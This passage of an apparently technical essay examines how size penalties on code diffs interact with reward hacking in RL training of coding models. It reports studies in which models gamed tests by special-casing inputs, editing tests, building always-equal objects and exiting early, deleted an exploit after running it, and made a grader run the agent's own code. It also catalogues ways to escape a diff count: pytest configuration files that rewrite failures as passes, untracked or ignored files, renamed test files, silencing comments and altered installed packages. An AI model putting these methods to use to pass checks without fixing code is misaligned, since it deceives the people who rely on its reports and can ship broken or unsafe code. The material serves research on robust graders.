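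A Debian maintainer's change to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, is an even clearer case of the same text having different effects. The maintainer wanted to silence warnings from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, and traced them to a line that occurred in two places. Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, explains that one copy was harmless and unnecessary, while the other fed unpredictable data into the random number generator. The maintainer asked on the developers' mailing list about removing both lines, received two encouraging replies and removed them.

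After that, almost the only thing that varied was the process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program. Many administrators use SSH keys to log in to servers, and Debian systems could produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The generated numbers still looked random within any single run, and Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have found the problem.

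The fault lasted from September 2006 to May 2008. Debian's advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), told users to replace every key that OpenSSL had generated on an affected system. DSA keys were unsafe even if users had only signed or logged in with them on such a system.

Changes to settings can have even wider effects. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, changed the permissions on a database so that users could see details of tables they already had access to. Cloudflare (2025) reports in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a query elsewhere, which listed a table's columns without specifying the database, then began to return duplicates. These doubled the size of a file that helps to identify bots. The software reading the file allowed at most 200 entries and crashed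 because it didn't properly handle a longer one. Visitors to Cloudflare's customers' sites saw error pages, and most traffic took about three hours to recover.

The permission change did what the engineers intended. The query, the limit and the missing error handling already existed, so a reviewer would not have seen any of them in the diff. Cloudflare doesn't give the length of the change, which may have been more than one line.

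The company's next large outage, on 5 December, started with a change closer to a flipped flag. Engineers turned off an internal testing tool that customers' traffic didn't use. They had used the same off switch many times, but never on a rule of this type, and this time it triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. The setting reached every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports in *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* that the outage affected about 28% of its web traffic for roughly 25 minutes. The company has since finished a programme of repairs, which included safer ways to release configuration changes and limits on the damage from a failure.

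### How often small changes go wrong

Famous failures give no idea of how often small changes cause trouble. On average, small changes are safer than large ones.

*Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, by Purushothaman and Perry, is the best-known study of how often one-line changes are wrong. It found that fewer than 4% were faulty in part of a telephone-switching system, compared with the half that an industry expert had claimed. That part had nearly 2 million lines of code and 72,258 recorded changes to files. A change counted as faulty if a later bug fix altered the same lines. The share of faulty changes rose with size, to nearly 50% for changes of more than 500 lines.

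However, the risk rose much more slowly than the length. A 500-line change was only about 12 times as likely to cause an error as a one-line change, so a penalty proportional to length would exaggerate the difference in risk. The comparison is rough, because the study counts a long change once even if it contains several errors.

The figures also leave out much of the harm this kind of edit can do. Purushothaman and Perry counted only errors in the changed lines and left effects on other parts of the program for future work. By that method, the 48 callers of `list_orders` would not count unless someone later repaired the default.

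Studies that trace faults through later fixes can miss those caused by deletions. *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes* (Purushothaman and Perry, 2005), the journal version of the study, reports that deleting up to ten lines caused no faults. But its method could hardly have found a fault caused by deleting a check, since a later fix can't alter a line that is no longer there. Morita and colleagues excluded commits that added no lines because their defect-labelling method can't detect faults in them either.

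However, the journal version also reports that nearly 40% of the changes that fixed faults led to further faults. Fixing faults is the task in most of the training set-ups described so far.

Later research also found that large changes are defective more often. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* used the number of added lines, among other measures, to predict which changes in 11 projects would cause defects, and 68% of its predictions were right. In *Bridging Expert Knowledge with Deep Learning Techniques for Just-In-Time Defect Prediction* (2024), more than 40% of the largest commits were defective. *KG-Commit* (2026) notes that size is still a standard measure in this field.

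The way researchers label defects probably explains some of the difference between 4% and 50%, though I would not expect it to explain all of it. Morita and colleagues point out that a change with more lines gives later fixes more lines to touch, so researchers are more likely to label it as defective.

### Why the average may not hold in training

The 4% figure comes from developers who were trying to do the job properly and whose colleagues inspected their code. Purushothaman and Perry give inspection as a likely reason why the figure was so far below the expert's 50%. A developer who notices that a test passes once the signature check is removed will normally understand why the check has to stay, but a reward based only on test results and edit size gives a policy no incentive to keep it.

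Training also changes which edits are common. Suppose 2% of a policy's short, passing edits are harmful at first. If the harmful edits are shorter than the sound ones and therefore earn more reward, each update makes them more likely, and their share grows. The initial rate therefore doesn't show how common harmful edits will be after training.

Someone deliberately looking for a harmful edit would also have reason to choose a small one. Schneier (2014), in *Was the iOS SSL Flaw Deliberate?*, did not know whether somebody had planted Apple's extra `goto fail`, but wrote that if he were planting such a flaw, "this is exactly how I would do it". ImperialViolet attributed the line to a mistake, though, and the security researcher Steve Bellovin thought it would have been clumsy work for a professional attacker. A policy can arrive at a similar edit without any such intention if the edit earns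 a higher reward.

Selecting for short edits can also favor correct fixes. When Rajan asked a model for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and didn't show it the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the reference fix. The model may have remembered some of them from its training data, but Rajan also offers the simpler explanation that for a small bug, the shortest passing patch is often the correct one. Selecting for short edits helps less when the correct fix is long.

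## How can a small edit make tests pass without a fix?

A test affects the reward only through a chain of steps that ends in a short report. An edit that interferes with one of these steps can make a failing test disappear from the report or look like a pass. Most such edits are one to ten lines long. They change the tests, the test runner's settings, or the code under repair.

### From a test to a reward

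In the electricity example, the failing test could look like this:

```python
def test_november_night():
    assert adjustment(11, 23) == -10
```

Suppose that the faulty function returns 5 for that hour. Programmers run tests with a test runner, which for Python is usually pytest. A run has roughly six steps:

1. **Collection.** pytest reads its settings files and searches the project for functions whose names start with `test`.
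2. **Setup.** It prepares what each test needs, such as a temporary database, and passes over any test that someone has marked to be skipped.
3. **Execution.** It runs the test's code, which calls the function under repair.
4. **Assertion.** The `assert` line compares the function's answer with the expected value. If they differ, Python raises an exception and pytest records a failure.
5. **Report.** pytest prints which tests passed, failed or were skipped.
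6. **Exit status.** The process ends and leaves a number for whatever program started it. Zero means that no test failed.

The grader, which turns the outcome into a reward, usually uses only the last two steps. Some graders check that the exit status is 0. Others look for particular tests in the report and require each to have passed.

Apart from the nine-line configuration change, every edit in this table is shorter than the six-line reference fix:

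| Edit | Step where it acts | Approximate size | What happens to the failing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming the test so that its name no longer starts with `test` | Collection | 1 line, 1 token | pytest doesn't find it |
| Marking the test to be skipped | Setup | 1 line | pytest finds it but doesn't run it |
| Special-casing the tested input | Execution | 2 lines | The function returns −10 for this hour only |
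| Ending the process early with status 0 | Execution | 1 or 2 lines | The run stops before pytest can record a failure |
| Changing the expected value from −10 to 5 | Assertion | 1 line, 2 tokens | The test now demands the wrong answer |
| Loosening the assertion to accept any number | Assertion | 1 line | Any numerical answer passes |
| Returning an object that counts as equal to everything | Assertion | 4 or 5 lines | The comparison succeeds whatever the expected value is |
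| Changing the runner's configuration to rewrite results | Report | 9 lines | pytest lists the failure as a pass |

Whether one of these edits earns a reward depends on how the grader checks the results. If the policy skips or renames the test, the other tests still pass and the exit status is 0, so a grader that checks only the exit status rewards the edit, but one that looks for `test_november_night` among the passed tests does not. The second grader also rejects an early exit, because it cuts the report short. The remaining edits make the test appear to pass normally, so both graders reward them.

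The edits that can make tests pass also depend on which files the policy can change. Zhu and colleagues, Ke and colleagues and *CROCODIL* all train on single functions or short programs. Their policies can't edit the tests or the runner's settings, but they can special-case an input and, unless the grader guards against it, end the process or return an object that equals everything. A policy that works on a whole project, as in Li and colleagues' training, can also pass by editing the tests or settings, unless the grader restores them before running the tests.

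Special-casing takes about two lines per tested input, so 20 failing inputs would take about 40 lines, far more than the real fix. An early exit or a configuration change is the same length no matter how many tests fail, so a size penalty discourages it less.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

It is often hard to tell whether a model has fixed a bug or only satisfied the tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this difficulty by giving models tests that contradict the task. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, where each task is a programming puzzle that one function can solve. A language model then altered the tests in one of two ways:

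- In the "one-off" version, it changed a single expected value. A test that rightly demanded 4 might now demand 5.
- In the "conflicting" version, it added an assertion that contradicted an existing one, so the tests might demand both 4 and 5 for the same input.

For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that the developer's original fix or an empty patch could still pass. This left 349 tasks in each version. The LiveCodeBench versions have 103 tasks each, but the researchers had no standard solutions to check them against.

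The prompt told models to follow the written specification and not to modify the tests. If the tests were flawed, they were supposed to stop and explain why. On SWE-bench, the models could still edit the test files, and they received feedback when a submission failed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54% of the conflicting ones and 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The gap between the two benchmarks is probably partly due to what the models were able to do. On SWE-bench, they had tools for running commands and editing files. In the main LiveCodeBench set-up, they could only submit a function, so they couldn't change the tests.

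The low LiveCodeBench figure also depends on the strict prompt. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, changing only the prompt moved GPT-5's rate between 1% and 92%. The prompt mattered less on SWE-bench, where a looser one raised its rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66%.

Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. In a large project, even a shortcut may require the model to understand much of the code.

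### What the shortcuts looked like

In the smallest published example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 deleted one word from a test for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The test asserted that part of a copied object "is not" the same as the original's, and the model removed the `not`. It also added three lines of comments to justify the change. A size penalty that ignores comments would count only one token.

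In this case the model's edit corrected the test, because Zhong and colleagues had made the assertion wrong on purpose. The model broke the ban on editing tests, but its edit did not damage the library. A pass on *ImpossibleBench* therefore shows that the model either departed from the specification or changed a test without permission, and changing a test does not always harm the program.

GPT-5's change to Django, a framework for building websites, would do more harm. The altered test required one error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 used about 15 lines to wrap the error code in an object that counts as equal to any string. The test passed, but any other part of a website that compares an error code with a string to identify the error would now always find a match.

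GPT-4.1 special-cased a test in Sphinx, a documentation tool, with about six lines of code. The code checks for the name of the method that the test calls and returns the expected string. In another Django task, two assertions required different results from identical calls. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added roughly 17 lines that check for the test's input, count the calls and return a different answer the second time.

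A shortcut can pass a test without including a special case for it. One task was to make Django use the current names of two database options instead of the deprecated ones. The altered test required the deprecated name to take precedence when a user supplied both, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that does this, citing backward compatibility. The change affects everyone who supplies both names, and it would look like a reasonable design choice to someone who hadn't seen the specification.

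Models from different companies tended to use different shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 classify the attempts that passed. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passing attempts. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of test edits, always-equal objects, special-casing and stored state such as call counters, and each method accounted for more than 14% of their passing attempts. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the input, which is easy when a single expected value is wrong but harder when two assertions require different results from the same call.

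These preferences affect how well each defence works. Making the tests read-only was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but it did not prevent special-casing or always-equal objects. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, though models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Allowing models to stop and ask for a human reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

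### Ending the run early or rewriting its results

*ImpossibleBench* tested finished models, while *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when such shortcuts earn reward during training. The researchers trained four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on difficult programming-contest problems. The reward depended mainly on whether pytest reported a pass, and the policy could add its own files to the folder where pytest ran. This allowed three shortcuts: ending the process early, returning an object that equals anything it is compared with, and adding a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes.

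A stricter evaluator, which did not affect the reward, checked the same submissions. It ran each solution in a separate process without pytest, called the function directly and compared the answers as text. Under this check, an early exit produced no answer, an object that always compares as equal had to match the expected text, and nothing loaded the configuration file. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of the three mechanisms, passed under pytest and failed the stricter check.

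All four models learned to hack. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the process early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added a configuration file. Some of the Qwen models' submissions passed even the stricter check, mainly by hard-coding the test answers. In separate runs, a prompt that prohibited hacking delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it.

The models had learned about these mechanisms from the prompt or from documents in an earlier stage of training, so they did not have to discover them. The problems were also hard for models of this size, so honest attempts rarely earned a reward. The experiment shows that training can amplify a shortcut the model already knows about, which is a realistic worry because pytest's features are publicly documented.

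Hu and colleagues then gave other models ten passing programs from a hacking model as references for a new task. When the programs came from the model that favoured configuration files, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. With programs from the model that favoured early exits, the rates were 19%, 12% and zero. They suggest that the configuration file spread more easily because it resembles ordinary, reusable test infrastructure, while a bare exit command has no obvious connection with solving the problem.

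*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that a patch adding one configuration file can make nearly all SWE-bench tasks count as solved without repairing anything. The benchmark's grader applies the submitted patch to the project, restores the test files that the developer's own change had touched, and runs the tests. It keeps any other file the patch added. pytest automatically loads a configuration file with a certain name, and nine lines in that file are enough to rewrite every recorded result as a pass.

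Starting from a fresh copy of the project would not help, because the file is part of the patch. Restoring the tests would not help either, because the patch does not change them.

The file is the same length for every task. In the electricity example, a penalty based on diff lines would count 9 lines for the file and 12 for the reference fix. The file would also satisfy a limit of one changed file. However, it would be penalized more than a one-line fix.

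Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an auditing system that directs a coding agent to look for such weaknesses. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. When the researchers had an agent repair the benchmarks, the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack soon found another way to cheat on SWE-bench Verified. Because the agent was assigned to break the graders, the audit doesn't measure how often a model does so while trying to fix a bug.

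### When a skip or a changed expectation is right

Developers skip tests for good reasons. A test may need an operating system or hardware that the current machine doesn't have, or depend on an outside service that is temporarily down. Skipping it keeps an irrelevant failure from hiding a real one.

Changing a test's expected value is right when the requirement has changed. If the electricity company reduces its November discount from 10 to 8, a developer has to change both the function and the test. If the test kept the old value, the correct function would fail it.

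The test can also be wrong from the start. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, found training tasks whose tests required a misspelled word as the correct output, and others whose tests checked something unrelated to the task's description. A policy that spells the word correctly gets no reward on the first kind of task. Correcting the one misspelled word in the test would be a proper repair, but its size would not distinguish it from changing −10 to 5.

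Writing tests is part of ordinary programming, so a trainer can't treat every change to a test file as cheating. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents on tasks that asked for new tests, and the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps. They never added a skip marker or produced a version that passed while the project's original tests failed.

An agent that believes a test is wrong can report it and leave the decision to someone else. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested this on nine programming problems whose checkers rejected valid answers or relied on incorrect data. Eight models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made five attempts at each problem. They hacked in 85 of 360 attempts (23.6%), hard-coding an answer in 50 and editing the tests or their data in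 35. On nine other problems with sound checkers, the rate was close to zero.

The 23.6% figure is too high to describe models in general, because Gomez left out six models that rarely hacked in a preliminary run. It also includes every edit to the tests, even when the submitted solution was correct. When the agents had a tool for reporting faulty tests and a written policy against hacking, the rate fell to 5.3%, with no detectable change in the share of problems solved. Of the 19 remaining hacks, 15 were edits to the tests.

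### How common the shortcuts are in 2026

Zhong and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, Gomez and the Qwen Team did not apply size penalties. Their models gained nothing by choosing a one-line shortcut over a longer one, so the rates can't show how much a penalty would change that choice.

Newer models still take shortcuts when no honest solution exists. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives hacking rates for a set of impossible coding problems. Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Anthropic used its own problems, so these figures aren't directly comparable with *ImpossibleBench*'s.

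OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an evaluation of whether models exceed their permissions when facing difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This behaviour is related to editing tests to make them pass, but the evaluation didn't count such edits.

Shortcuts seem to be much rarer on tasks that an agent can finish honestly. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent set-ups on small projects, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs each, most of the agents never reported the work as done after taking the shortcut. Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding agents from OpenAI and Google, did so twice. Twelve runs per agent could easily miss a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred attempts.

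Figures from training are more relevant here, since a size penalty would apply then. The Qwen Team had an automated reviewer examine Qwen-Turbo's attempts at tasks built from real GitHub changes. Before these attempts, the team had removed from the environment several known ways to cheat.

| Behaviour | Share of all attempts | Share of these attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Any (all attempts) | 100% | 59.99% |
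| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tampering with the scripts that run the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Tampering with the tests or their expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |

All three behaviours were associated with a lower chance of passing, but they may not have caused it, because a model may turn to them mainly when a task is hard and an honest attempt has already failed. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution, by contrast, passed 72.34% of the time.

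Many attempts that used these shortcuts were still rewarded, despite the lower pass rates. Multiplying the two columns shows that about 15% of all attempts fitted the code to the visible tests and passed, 3.4% tampered with the scripts and passed, and 1.7% tampered with the tests and passed. In some of these cases the shortcut may not have affected the result, but the training algorithm reinforces everything in a rewarded attempt, including edits that did not help it pass.

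Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports attempted and rewarded cheating separately. On a large group of coding environments, Claude Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in about 0.06% of training episodes. For earlier models, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5, the rate was 0.12% to 0.44%. A classifier flagged attempts far more often, in roughly 20 to 28% of episodes on the environments that the recent models shared.

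The classifier looks for attempts to obtain answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. Loosening an assertion or marking a test as skipped doesn't fit that description, so the 0.06% figure doesn't estimate how often such edits earn reward. At that rate, a run of one million episodes would still reward the kind of cheating the classifier does cover about 600 times.

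## Which changes does the diff leave out?

A size penalty applies only to the changes that are counted. An agent that works on a whole project usually runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and installed programs. It can edit any file there and run commands, but several filters can exclude the resulting changes from the size count used in the reward.

Suppose that a policy changes 2,440 lines while working on an online shop:

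| Stage | What drops out | Changed lines left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the policy changed | Nothing yet | 2,440 |
| The version-control system looks only inside the project's folder | 3 lines of an installed package | 2,437 |
| The diff skips files that nobody has added to version control | A new 30-line file | 2,407 |
| A path filter excludes generated code | 2,400 generated lines | 7 |
| The counter measures a single function | 1 line of a definition file and 1 setting | 5 |
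| The counter strips comments | 2 comments, one of which switches off a warning | 3 |

The penalty applies to three lines, but the tests may depend on any of the others. None of the four rewards compared earlier uses all these filters, but each filter has a sensible purpose.

### What Git compares

Most projects record their history as commits in Git. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* defines a tracked file as one that was in the last commit or has since been added with `git add`. All other files are untracked, and `git diff` doesn't show them. Python can still import an untracked file, so a policy can put most of its code in a new module, and a penalty based on `git diff` will count only the line that calls it. The policy can do this without hiding anything, since a new file stays untracked until someone runs `git add` on it.

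`git add` copies changes to a staging area, which holds the contents of the next commit. According to Git's manual for `git diff`, the command's different forms compare different things, so the count depends on which one the trainer chose:

| Command | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| `git diff` | Files on disk with the staging area | Untracked files and everything the policy has staged |
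| `git diff HEAD` | Files on disk with the latest commit | Untracked files and everything the policy has committed |
| `git diff START` | Files on disk with the commit where the task began | Untracked files |
| `git add -A`, then `git diff --cached START` | The staging area with the commit where the task began | Ignored files |

With either of the first two commands, the diff can be empty if the policy commits its work. The last command is the most complete, but it still misses ignored files, which a project lists in `.gitignore`, usually because they are logs or build output. According to Git's manual, `git add` silently skips these files unless someone names one exactly or uses the `--force` option.

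Adding a pattern to `.gitignore` adds one line to the diff, however many new files the pattern hides. Even that line can be avoided because, according to Git's manual on ignored files, Git also reads patterns from a file in its own data folder and another in the user's home folder, and neither appears in the project's diff. Ignore patterns don't affect files that Git already tracks, but an older version of the manual gives a separate command for ignoring uncommitted changes to those files.

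Some changes appear in the diff but add no lines to the count. Git gives no line count for a binary file, such as an image or a compiled program. It also normally counts no added or removed lines when a file is renamed without being edited. By default, pytest looks for tests only in files whose names start with `test_` or end with `_test.py`. Renaming `test_tariffs.py` to `tariff_checks.py` therefore removes every test in the file from an ordinary run without adding to the line count.

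A diff also compares two states of the files and omits what happened in between. Wang and colleagues mention a case Anthropic documented in which Claude Mythos Preview deleted an exploit after running it. They also describe how another model, IQuest-Coder-V1, got about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench by reading the project's history and copying the developers' fixes. A size penalty can't discourage this copying, because a copied reference fix is exactly the size the trainer wants.

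### Generated files, lockfiles and vendored code

Programs generate much of the code in a large project. For example, a parcel company might describe its web service in a short definition file and run a generator that turns the file into client code for several programming languages. If the company changes `weight: integer` to `weight: decimal` in the definition, the generator might rewrite 2,400 lines.

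If the penalty counts those lines, a one-line correction is penalized as 2,401 lines. The policy could make the test pass with a much smaller penalty by hand-editing the one generated line that rounds the weight. Excluding generated files, either by listing them or by limiting `git diff` to certain folders, reduces the penalty for the proper correction to one line, but it also removes the penalty for the hand edit.

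A hand edit to a generated file lasts until somebody runs the generator again. If the grader's build runs it, the edit disappears before the tests start. In a project where developers commit the generated files and seldom regenerate them, the edit can last for months. Then a developer changes a part of the definition unrelated to the bug, the generator overwrites the edit, and the bug returns in that developer's diff.

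Trainers have similar reasons to exclude three other kinds of file:

- **Lockfiles** record the exact version of every package that a project installs, including packages that other packages need. Updating one package can rewrite hundreds of lines. If the penalty ignores the file, a policy can move a package back to an old version for free.
- **Snapshots** are saved copies of a program's output, which tests compare with its current output. One command replaces them all with whatever the program produces now. That is right after an intended redesign, but it also makes a test accept a wrong answer.
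- **Vendored code** is a copy of somebody else's package inside the project's own folder. An upgrade can change thousands of lines that the policy didn't write. A hand edit there reaches users along with the rest of the project and stays until the next upgrade.

The descriptions of the four rewards don't mention excluding files by path, and only Li and colleagues' reward covers a whole project. The risk is therefore clearest for trainers who extend size penalties to whole projects and find that legitimate, automatically generated changes make up most of the size count.

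### Code outside the measured function

Counting edits in only one function is safe if the policy can submit only that function, as in the work of Zhu and colleagues, but not if the policy can also edit the rest of the file. The payment service's `REQUIRE_SIGNATURE` setting is outside every function, so a function-level count would miss the change from `True` to `False`.

A counter that compares only function bodies also misses changes elsewhere in a function's definition. It ignores the first line, which contains the default values, so changing the default of `include_cancelled` in the online shop would incur no size penalty. It also ignores Python's decorators, which are lines above a function that change how it behaves. Deleting `@login_required` from above a page's function could open the page to everyone without changing the body.

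A change across several files can include edits to settings, dependency versions and database definitions as well as to functions. *CROCODIL* argues that function-level training should extend to these larger changes because they consist of many function edits, but adding up the function edits would leave out the other three kinds. *CROCODIL*'s own tasks avoid the problem by giving the model the rest of the developer's change as context and asking it to write only the remaining function.

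### Comments that give instructions

Zhu and colleagues and *CROCODIL* strip comments before measuring edit distance, so that a model doesn't pay for explaining its work. Most comments have no effect on a program, but some are instructions to the tools that build or check it:

| Comment | Language | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `# type: ignore` | Python | The type checker, which looks for values of the wrong kind, accepts that line |
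| `# pragma: no cover` | Python | The coverage tool, which reports the code that no test runs, leaves that code out of its report |
| `/* eslint-disable */` | JavaScript | The linter, which looks for likely mistakes, ignores the rest of the file |
| `//go:build ignore` | Go | The compiler normally leaves out the whole file |

A build constraint, which is a comment at the top of a Go file, can stop all the tests in that file from running, and a counter that strips comments would not count it as a change. Developers also use build constraints legitimately, for code that works on only one operating system.

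The other three comments help a policy only if its reward depends on the tool that reads them. Zhu and colleagues reward passing tests, so silencing a type checker would not raise their model's reward. In Rust, *CROCODIL*'s language, such instructions are usually attributes like `#[allow(unused)]`. These are code, so they are still counted after comments are stripped.

When a checking tool decides the reward, one short instruction can earn it without the task being solved. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs along with proofs that a computer checks. The proof checker accepts some instructions to assume a fact without proof or to skip part of the program. The researchers' audit gives any submission that adds such an instruction a score of −2 or less, whatever its length, but allows those that the task's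 original author wrote. An honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1, and never submitting anything scores −1.5.

### Changes outside the project

Commands can change things that Git doesn't track. A policy can edit the files of an installed package or install a different version. It can set an environment variable, a named value that programs read when they start, to turn off a feature or point the program at another server. It can also restart a service, change its settings, or correct a database row directly. Any of these actions can make a failing test pass while leaving the diff empty.

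An agent may also act outside its own container. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave agents broken live systems to repair. In an early version of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 sent data to the grader's container that made the grader run the agent's code. The researchers blame a badly built task, which left out some of the submission requirements. They had reviewed that version before the final benchmark, so the incident is evidence that a model can do this but doesn't measure how often it happens.

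Many environment changes are ordinary work, such as installing a newer package that a program needs or restarting a stuck service. A penalty on the size of the diff doesn't count environment changes, whether or not they are appropriate.

### Grading on a clean copy

Clean-copy scoring applies only the submitted diff to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there. The alternative is to run the tests in the container where the agent worked, with everything it left behind. Wang and colleagues call sharing an environment between an agent and its grader an isolation failure, because any change to that environment can affect the result.

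Suppose a theatre's website uses an installed package to display local times. A test expects a July performance to start at 19:30, but the site shows 18:30 because its code always sets the package to winter time. The proper fix changes six lines of the site's code. Instead, the policy runs a command that adds one line to the package, making it add an hour to every time that falls in summer. The package is outside the project's folder, so the diff is empty.

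In the agent's own container, the test uses the altered package and passes. Because the diff is empty, the policy gets full credit under a size penalty. Zhu and colleagues' formula would give the empty diff a reward of 0.25, but a proper repair with a token distance of 0.150, like the one in the electricity example, would get only 0.10.

A clean copy has the package in its original state. The grader applies an empty diff, so the site shows 18:30 and the test fails. The same formula gives −0.2.

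If the theatre receives only the diff, its website will still show the wrong time, just as it does in the clean copy. If the policy worked directly on the theatre's server, the website would show the right time until somebody reinstalled the package. Meanwhile, any other program on that server that used the package correctly would be off by an hour all summer.

Clean-copy scoring can also reject a correct repair. Suppose the fault is in the package and a newer version fixes it. The right change is one line in the project's list of dependencies. But a fresh copy often starts from a stored image that contains the old version, so the test fails unless the grader reinstalls the packages. Reinstalling takes time and usually needs network access, which trainers may have cut off to stop the policy from looking up answers.

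The table shows separately whether a change survives until grading and whether it reaches the user. It is based on the assumptions that the submission contains all changes to tracked files, that the penalty may count only some of those changes, and that the user receives only the submission.

| Change | Does it survive to grading in the agent's container? | Does it survive to grading on a clean copy? | Does it survive to the user? |
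|---|---|---|---|
| New file that nobody added to Git | Yes | No | No |
| Hand edit to ignored build output | Yes, unless the grader rebuilds it | No | No |
| Hand edit to a committed generated file | Yes, unless the grader regenerates it | Yes, unless the grader regenerates it | Until the next regeneration |
| Older version in a lockfile | If somebody reinstalls the packages | If the grader reinstalls the packages | Yes, at the next installation |
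| Rewritten snapshot | Yes, unless the grader restores it | Yes, unless the grader restores it | As a test that accepts the wrong output |
| Setting outside the measured function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comment that silences a checking tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altered installed package | Yes | No | No |
| Environment variable | If the tests start from the same session | No | No |
| Altered service or database | Until a restart or reset | No | No |

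Clean-copy scoring prevents the policy from benefiting from most unsubmitted changes. It does not address changes that the submission contains but the count omits, such as the setting, the comment and the edit to a generated file, which do reach users. It also does not remove harmful edits that the count includes, such as the nine-line runner-configuration file that defeats SWE-bench.

The new file in the first row can also be a legitimate part of a solution. If the grader builds the submission with plain `git diff`, it omits a module that the rest of the fix needs, and the policy fails because it didn't run `git add`. Staging all changes before making the diff keeps the file in the submission and includes it in the size count.

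### The XZ Utils backdoor

People have exploited the gap between the code that others review and the code that runs. XZ Utils is a set of compression programs for Linux and similar systems. In early 2024, two of its releases contained a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. Freund (2024) reported it on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, after noticing that remote logins were using too much processor time. With the altered library, the time for a failed login rose from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds.

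The public Git repository held most of the backdoor, but not the part that activated it. The project published each release as an archive of files for others to build, and Freund found that the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a build script with an extra line that wasn't in the repository. When somebody built the software, this happened:

1. The extra line ran a hidden script during configuration, the step that adapts a build to the computer.
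2. The script checked that it was on the right kind of Linux system and that the build was for a Debian or RPM package.
3. If so, it changed the build instructions.
4. The build then added a malicious compiled file to XZ's compression library.

Some Linux distributions had modified their remote-login server, which made it load this library indirectly. The malicious code could then replace a function that the server uses to check keys.

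The script and the compiled file came from two binary files in the repository, disguised as damaged and compressed test samples. *The xz attack shell script* points out that the folder already held many such samples, and that its README described many of them as handmade, with no better source code than the files themselves. A reviewer would have seen the new files listed in the diff, but no readable lines from them.

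In *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024), the project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, reports that a co-maintainer known as Jia Tan had made and signed both archives. Collin left the binary files in the repository's history because they are harmless without the trigger, which was never in the repository. A library built from a clean copy of the repository would therefore have been safe, just as a clean copy of the theatre's website does not contain the altered package.

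Regenerating files did not help, however, because it removes only hand edits made to the output, not those made to the inputs. Bunk (2024) notes in *New supply-chain security tool* that Debian regenerated the configuration files when it built the affected packages. The altered script was one of the sources for those files, so the generator carried the extra line into the new output.

The attacker in this case planned the deception over a long period and had permission to publish releases. The case shows how a change can escape a diff, but it isn't evidence that a model in training would look for such a route. A policy could still produce the same kind of mismatch by accident, for example by patching an installed package because that was the quickest way to pass.

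### Repairs that a restart undoes

Some tasks have no diff to submit. Fu and colleagues' benchmark has 20 tasks in which part of a running system is failing, such as a messaging service with too few database connections. Many of the faults are in settings or in the state of a running service. The agent repairs these by changing the live system, so a line count would be zero whether the repair was good or bad.

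The grader therefore measures behaviour. After the agent finishes, the grader keeps sending traffic to the system and checks speed and errors. To see whether the repair holds, it also restarts the affected service or repeats what triggered the fault. It then checks that the agent hasn't damaged protected data or changed things outside the task. Ten combinations of model and agent software made 3,000 attempts in total. The best, which used GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 59% of its attempts.

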